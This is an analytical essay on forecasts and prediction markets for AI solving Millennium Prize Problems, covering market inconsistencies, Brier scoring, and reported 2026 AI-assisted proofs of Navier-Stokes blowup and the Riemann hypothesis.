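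That median was unstable before it settled. In late 2024 it was October 2039. By January 2025 it was December 2033, with 14 forecasters on Metaculus and a 39.3% chance before 2030. By August 2025, with 18 forecasters, the median had moved later, to August 2035, and the chance before 2030 had fallen to 26.8%. No event in mathematics explains the initial shift of almost six years in about two months. With so few forecasters, one or two new forecasts can move the median by years.

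Forecasters did better on a question with a short deadline. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, asked about a solution before July 2025. In late 2024, 73 forecasters gave it a median probability of 1%. Manifold's *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems* had almost the same deadline and stood at 8% in January 2025, with 40 traders. Both resolved no, giving Brier scores of 0.0001 and 0.0064. Small probabilities on Manifold tend to be too high because correcting them pays little. A trader who bet on no in January would have earned about 9% in play money by July.

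### Two markets that contradicted each other

In July 2025, one Manifold user had two markets open whose titles differed only in capitalization. The probability for 2025–2029 was 55% in *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* and 31% in *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*

Both markets required an autonomous solution and a peer-reviewed paper, but they dated the solution differently. The 55% market used the date the peer-reviewed paper first became public. The 31% market also accepted the date of a preprint, a version posted before peer review. Any preprint comes out before the journal paper, so a solution that counted for 2025–2029 in the 55% market would also count in the 31% market. The 31% market should therefore have had the higher price.

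Another rule made the contradiction worse. If AI had not solved a problem by 2051, the 31% market would resolve "Not Applicable" and Manifold would return the traders' mana. Its prices were therefore probabilities on the assumption that AI would succeed by 2051. The 55% market gave a 90% chance of success by the end of 2049, so on the same assumption the probability for 2025–2029 should have been about 55/90, or 61%. The 31% price was about half that. The rules on autonomy also differed slightly, since only the 55% market explicitly allowed people to curate training data, but that cannot account for a gap of 30 percentage points.

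A trader could have made a guaranteed profit from this. A "yes" share for 2025–2029 in the 31% market cost 0.31 mana, and a "no" share for the same years in the 55% market cost 0.45, for a total of 0.76. The "yes" share would pay 1 mana if a qualifying journal paper came out by the end of 2029, and the "no" share would pay 1 mana if none did, so the trader would gain at least 0.24 mana.

Traders in a busy market would have bought these shares until the prices agreed, but only 46 people had traded in the 55% market, for a total of about 2,400 mana. Manifold gives every new user 1,000 mana to start with. Buying even a few shares would have moved the price and used up most of the profit. Any remaining profit might not have been paid out for years, and the trader could not have turned it into cash. Very few people had a reason to compare the two markets, so the contradiction could persist.

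The same user's yes-or-no market on a solution before 2030 stood at 31% in July 2025. It had 173 traders and about 66,000 mana in trades, more than 25 times the volume of the 55% market. The 55% was therefore probably a result of thin trading, and 31% better reflects what Manifold's users believed.

Other Manifold markets from 2025 were roughly consistent with 31%. In May, *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* was at 39%, though with only ten traders. It required that AI be the principal solver and that the solution be published in a journal and generally accepted, but not that Clay recognize it. In October, *Will Artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2050?* was at 84%, with 41 traders. LEAP's median would reach about 79% by 2050 if its pace for the 2030s continued.

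### A deadline in the title and another in the market

Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* had "by the end of 2028" in its title, but trading was set to close at the end of 2027, a mismatch that a user had pointed out in the comments. In May 2026, its price was 27%, with 117 traders. If the chance of a solution was the same each month, 27% by the end of 2028 would mean only about 18% by the end of 2027. Traders with the same expectations about AI could therefore have disagreed about the price because they assumed different deadlines.

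The comments also show how hard it is to define an AI solution by example. One user explained that something like the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians proved in 1976 by using a computer to check many cases, would not count. The user did count AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system that learned to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. Another user objected that these examples gave no way to decide whether a new case would count.

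Manifold's users agreed with press coverage of Google DeepMind's project about which problems would be solved first. By February 2026, ten traders had bet on Manifold's *Which Millenium Problems will be among the last 3 to be solved?*. P versus NP was at 67%, the Hodge conjecture at 64%, the Riemann hypothesis at 58%, Yang-Mills at 46%, Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer at 34% and Navier-Stokes at 17%. Exactly three of the six must be among the last three, so the probabilities should have added up to 300%. They added up to 286%, a small error for a market with so few traders.

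### Real money on the prize

Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade with real money, had contracts on when the Clay institute would next award a Millennium Prize to anyone. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* listed prices in June 2026 that implied a 3% chance of an award before 2027, 13% before 2028, 33% before 2029, 38% before 2030 and 58% before 2035.

An award is harder to get than a proof, so one might expect Kalshi's prices to be lower than the other forecasts. For dates around 2030, they were not:

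| Source | Forecast made | What had to happen | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute (median expert) | Aug–Sep 2025 | Clay reports a solution by AI, or with substantial help from it, by the end of 2030 | 20% |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | A journal publishes an autonomous AI solution before 2030 | 26.5% |
| Manifold | July 2025 | A qualifying autonomous AI proof is public before 2030 | 31% |
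| Solflare (Kalshi prices) | June 2026 | Clay awards a prize to anyone before 2030 | 38% |

Kalshi's contracts did not require AI, which partly explains the difference. In April 2025, Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved*, with 100 traders, stood at 47% for a proof by anyone, recognised by the Clay institute, before 2030. But mathematicians had solved one problem in 25 years without AI, so counting proofs made without it cannot justify much of a difference.

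Kalshi's early prices are hard to defend given the two-year wait between publication and an award. For an award before 2028, a qualifying outlet had to have published the solution by the end of 2025. By June 2026, traders could check that all six problems had still been open at the start of the year, so the right price was close to zero, but "before 2028" stood at 13%. Traders put an award before 2029 at 33%, although it required publication by the end of 2026 and a decision from the institute within a year of the wait ending.

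Too little money was traded to correct these prices. Octagon AI (2026) counted 5,537 contracts traded by April 2026, each paying at most one dollar. On 2 February, the price of "before 2035" jumped from 49% to 74%, and two days later it fell to 58%. "Before 2028" dropped from 40% to 16% on 10 February. In April, a "no" share on "before 2028" cost 86 cents, so a buyer who knew the Clay rules could expect to gain about 16% in roughly 20 months. That is a good return, but few people would study the prize rules to earn it on a few hundred dollars.

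Kalshi's contracts also required "a positive proof as originally stated", a condition that the Clay rules do not have, so a counterexample or disproof would not count. The institute could therefore award a prize for Navier-Stokes or P versus NP, and Kalshi's traders would argue about how the contracts should resolve. A market that Struct tracked, with 228 traders and $50,000 in volume, had looser rules. It would have resolved yes if, by the end of 2025, the institute had announced either an award or that someone had solved one of the problems.

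## The proofs of 2026 and what they do to the forecasts

AI settled two of the six open Millennium Prize Problems within eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026. A mathematician contributed ideas to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, while for Navier-Stokes people mostly steered the AI. The Riemann proof confirms a conjecture, while the Navier-Stokes result shows that the equations can break down. Because of these differences, one result can meet a forecasting question's criteria when the other doesn't.

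### How OpenAI found the Navier-Stokes proof

On 1 September 2026, researchers at OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They had been training a new model since 28 August and decided to try it on all the open Millennium problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how they gave different versions of each problem to separate groups of AI agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that a fluid's flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

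About 100 agents first solved an easier problem in roughly 50 hours, showing that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction), can break down. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium Prize Problems to Navier-Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and check it in Lean. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

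*Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (OpenAI, 2026) constructs a flow in which a force acts on a fluid initially at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time while its total energy stays bounded. Some force would produce any given motion of an incompressible fluid, so the difficulty is to find a motion that breaks down while the force stays smooth. In this flow, fluid spirals into a thin column that shrinks as it speeds up. This motion alone would need an infinite force around the column, so the proof adds rapidly oscillating pulses whose effects cancel the infinite part.

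### Does a forced breakdown count?

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether a breakdown under an applied force meets the Clay institute's formulation. The official problem description settles this. Its author, Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, lists four statements and asks for a proof of any one of them. Statements A and B are that a fluid with no force on it always stays smooth. Statements C and D are that a fluid can break down, and both explicitly allow a smooth force. (A and C concern unbounded space, while in B and D the flow repeats periodically.)

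OpenAI proved C and D. The description requires the force in C to fade quickly at large distances and times, and OpenAI's force does, because it is zero outside a bounded region of space and time. The proof does not settle whether a fluid with no force on it always stays smooth, but the description does not also require that. The Clay institute decides whether a solution answers the description, but Fefferman himself told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved" (*AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*).

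OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the prize. The Next Web took this as a sign that the company doubted whether its result met the criteria, but the inference is weak because the Clay institute takes no submissions and OpenAI states outright that the result resolves the problem. For forecasters, it matters more whether OpenAI gets the proof into a journal, because the two-year wait starts only with a qualifying publication.

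### Who gets the credit

The AI built on an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed over several years. According to Quanta Magazine, they combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. Each solution needed a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, so their result did not solve the prize problem.

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that they had overcome this obstacle for the Euler equations, with help from several AI models. OpenAI accepts that they got that result first, and later realised that the rumour had been about them. Axios reported that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had taken its research direction from their work, and whether private material from Codex had played a part. The OpenAI mathematician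 Sébastien Bubeck denied using the pair's prompts or proofs, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, though OpenAI's method for Navier-Stokes was similar to theirs. OpenAI thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but cannot rule it out.

The dispute does not affect whether the proof is correct. It could affect a forecasting question that requires an autonomous solution, because an idea that reached the model from unpublished work would be a human contribution. It could also complicate the prize, because the Clay Mathematics Institute can include people whose earlier insights contributed to a solution in an award. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa might therefore receive money even if OpenAI wants none.

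### Alpöge and Claude

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's letter about it in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge thought of combining two techniques that worked in a simpler setting and found the analogous situation for the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline starts with an OpenAI result of 6 October and ends on 16 November with a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions.

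The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organisations that support Lean and its library, endorsed the declaration. Two of the programs that checked the proof have themselves been formally proved to be unable to accept a false proof.

But nobody can yet read the proof as ordinary mathematics. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). He expects other mathematicians to simplify the argument massively, perhaps very soon.

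### What the Clay institute wrote

In September, the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote that the Navier-Stokes problem had "apparently been settled". The institute was no firmer in a statement on 4 December, when it referred to "claims" that someone had settled the problem. In the same statement, it called Alpöge's announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and said it expected that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous.

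The press made this sound like a refusal to pay. One example is AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Techkoll's *Clay-institutet kallar Riemannbeviset historiskt men kräver mänsklig förståelse* (2026) lists another, from The Decoder, with the words "won't pay". The institute wrote nothing about withholding money, and the two-year wait meant that nobody could have received a prize two weeks after a proof's release.

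The word "required", which the headlines picked up, matters for forecasts. The Clay Mathematics Institute's 2018 rules require general acceptance and "rigorous examination" but do not mention understanding, which the institute now appears to regard as part of acceptance. Mathematicians could easily need more than two years to understand a proof of 17 million lines, unless someone finds a much shorter version.

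### Applying the questions to the two proofs

The table shows how the two proofs stood in early December 2026 against five conditions that forecasting questions use.

| Condition | Navier-Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous solution | Disputed: the AI wrote the argument, but people steered the agents | No: Alpöge contributed ideas |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Not yet, but referees have a paper of about 165 pages to examine | Not yet, and no readable proof exists |
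| Recognition by the Clay institute | Not yet ("apparently been settled") | Not yet |
| Substantial assistance from AI | Yes | Yes |
| "A positive proof as originally stated" | Disputed | Yes |

The dispute over autonomy depends on small differences in wording. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* rules out "any human assistance during the solution process". OpenAI's researchers chose which insights to pass between groups, which seems to break that rule. But a reply in the market's comments describes the test as whether a human provided "any part of the solution". The proof might qualify under that test, because the insights the researchers passed on came from the agents.

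Kalshi's condition, "a positive proof as originally stated", is ambiguous only for Navier-Stokes. OpenAI proved C and D, two of the four statements in the official description, which could count as a positive proof. But OpenAI describes C and D as the versions that would give a disproof, so either reading is defensible.

Several Manifold markets do not depend on the Clay institute. Manifold's market on a solution before 2032, for example, could resolve yes years before a prize is awarded. The market on Google DeepMind counts only a Navier-Stokes solution from the team that includes the mathematician Javier Gómez Serrano, and Manifold at one point had it at 13%. A trader who bought "yes" because they expected AI to solve Navier-Stokes soon would have been right about that, but OpenAI's proof does not count in this market.

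### The earliest dates for a prize

The Clay institute can relax its publication requirements if experts advise it to, and the Lean checks should make that advice easy to get. If the institute accepted the original online releases as publication, it could consider Navier-Stokes on 8 September 2028 at the earliest and the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2028, but it has shown no sign of wanting to hurry.

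If journals instead took a year to publish each proof, the wait would end in September 2029 for Navier-Stokes and in November 2029 for the Riemann hypothesis. That would leave the institute almost 16 months to evaluate the first proof and about 13 months to evaluate the second by the end of 2030.

Neither proof can earn a prize by LEAP's 2027 date, but LEAP's criteria require the institute to report a solution, not to award the prize. If the institute wrote before the end of 2027 that Navier-Stokes was settled, without the qualifier "apparently", LEAP's organisers would have to decide whether that was enough. The question could still resolve yes, even though the two-year wait made it look like the safest one to answer no.

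Both proofs have a chance of qualifying by 2030, even if LEAP's organisers insist on a full evaluation. The main uncertainty is now what journals and the institute will do. The Navier-Stokes proof looks more likely to qualify first because it has a paper that people can read, although the dispute over credit could slow a decision.

### Scoring 20% against 40%

The median expert and the median superforecaster gave about 20% for 2030, while Dan Mayland gave 40%. If the question resolves yes, the 20% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.64 and the 40% forecast 0.36. If it resolves no, the scores will be 0.04 and 0.16. Mayland would beat the median by 0.28 on a yes and trail it by 0.12 on a no. The two forecasts have the same expected score if the true chance is 30%, since 0.30 × 0.28 = 0.70 × 0.12.

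A single result cannot show who forecast better. If the true chance in 2025 was 20%, the median was the best possible forecast, but Mayland's would still have scored better one time in five. Someone who had declared a solution certain would beat them both if the answer is yes. Ranking forecasters requires many questions that do not all depend on the same event. LEAP's three dates do not meet that requirement, because the same two proofs could settle all of them.

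The resolution will also be weak evidence about whose view of AI was right. If the institute is slow, everyone who gave a low forecast will score well, whether they doubted the AI or the institute's speed.

### The Riemann forecasts

Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis alone are easier to judge, because they gave dates for the solution itself. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that days before Alpöge's announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus was 2035. Mowshowitz notes that it had been in the 2040s as recently as July.

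Häggström also writes that Terence Tao had suggested the year 2050 only a month before the announcement. Häggström links to a third party's post on X, which is weak evidence for what Tao said or how firmly he meant it.

Claude did worse than the people on Metaculus. When asked about a 40-day window, it put the chance of a proof at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Its Brier score was 0.999, where 1 is the worst possible. Mowshowitz thinks its biggest mistake was failing to treat the question itself as evidence. Someone who asks whether a famous conjecture will be proved in the next few weeks may have heard that it already has been.

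Part of the error on Metaculus came from old forecasts. Many users do not update their forecasts, so Mowshowitz assumes that they really expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. The shift from the 2040s to 2035 between July and November fits this, since it shows that some users had reacted to the news and that the published figure lagged behind what users expected.

Forecasters also could not see what the best models could do. OpenAI used a system that it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and Alpöge worked with an unreleased model from Anthropic. This is a good excuse for forecasts made in the summer but a weaker one for those made in November, because OpenAI had by then announced its model's abilities along with the Navier-Stokes proof. OpenAI's large October release of results also included a paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker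 form of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who followed the field closely had about six weeks of strong public evidence.

Forecasters still misjudged the pace. Those who estimated 2035 for the Riemann hypothesis after September expected it to be solved nearly a decade after Navier-Stokes, but the actual gap was 73 days. Few people knew how to compare the difficulty of two unsolved problems, let alone how hard each would be for an AI.

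Another explanation is that the Riemann hypothesis was easier than people had thought. Häggström dismisses this as mostly "cope" and cites a reply by Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI. Soares granted the point but argued that, if so, finding "radically more efficient AI algos" can also be easier than expected.

The problems may well have been easier than expected. Alpöge expects a much shorter proof, and Mayland had worried in 2025 that he was overestimating how hard these problems were for a machine. But estimating the difficulty was part of the forecasters' task, so this explanation doesn't excuse their forecasts. It also gives no reason to expect the remaining problems to take long. Soares's reply claims more than the evidence supports, because an AI can use Lean to check whether a proof is finished, while testing a new AI algorithm takes expensive experiments. His point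 still holds against anyone who uses "easier than expected" as a reason not to revise other forecasts.

### P versus NP after the Riemann proof

P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The week after Alpöge's announcement, traders on Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, priced a resolution before 2028 at more than 50%, up from 5% a week earlier, according to a post by the writer Patrick McKenzie that Mowshowitz quotes.

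A move from 5% to 50% raises the odds from 1:19 to 1:1. To justify it, the Riemann proof would have to be 19 times as likely if someone resolves P versus NP before 2028 as if nobody does. That is a lot to infer from one proof in a different area of mathematics. If the price had started at 15%, a factor of less than six would have been enough, so the jump may partly have corrected a price that was too low.

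Mowshowitz calls the move an overreaction, but agrees that the market should have been above 5% beforehand. He has no strong opinion on the new price for 2028. With 37 days left, traders put the chance of a verified resolution before 2027 at 16%, which he considers too high. He thinks the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 are too low.
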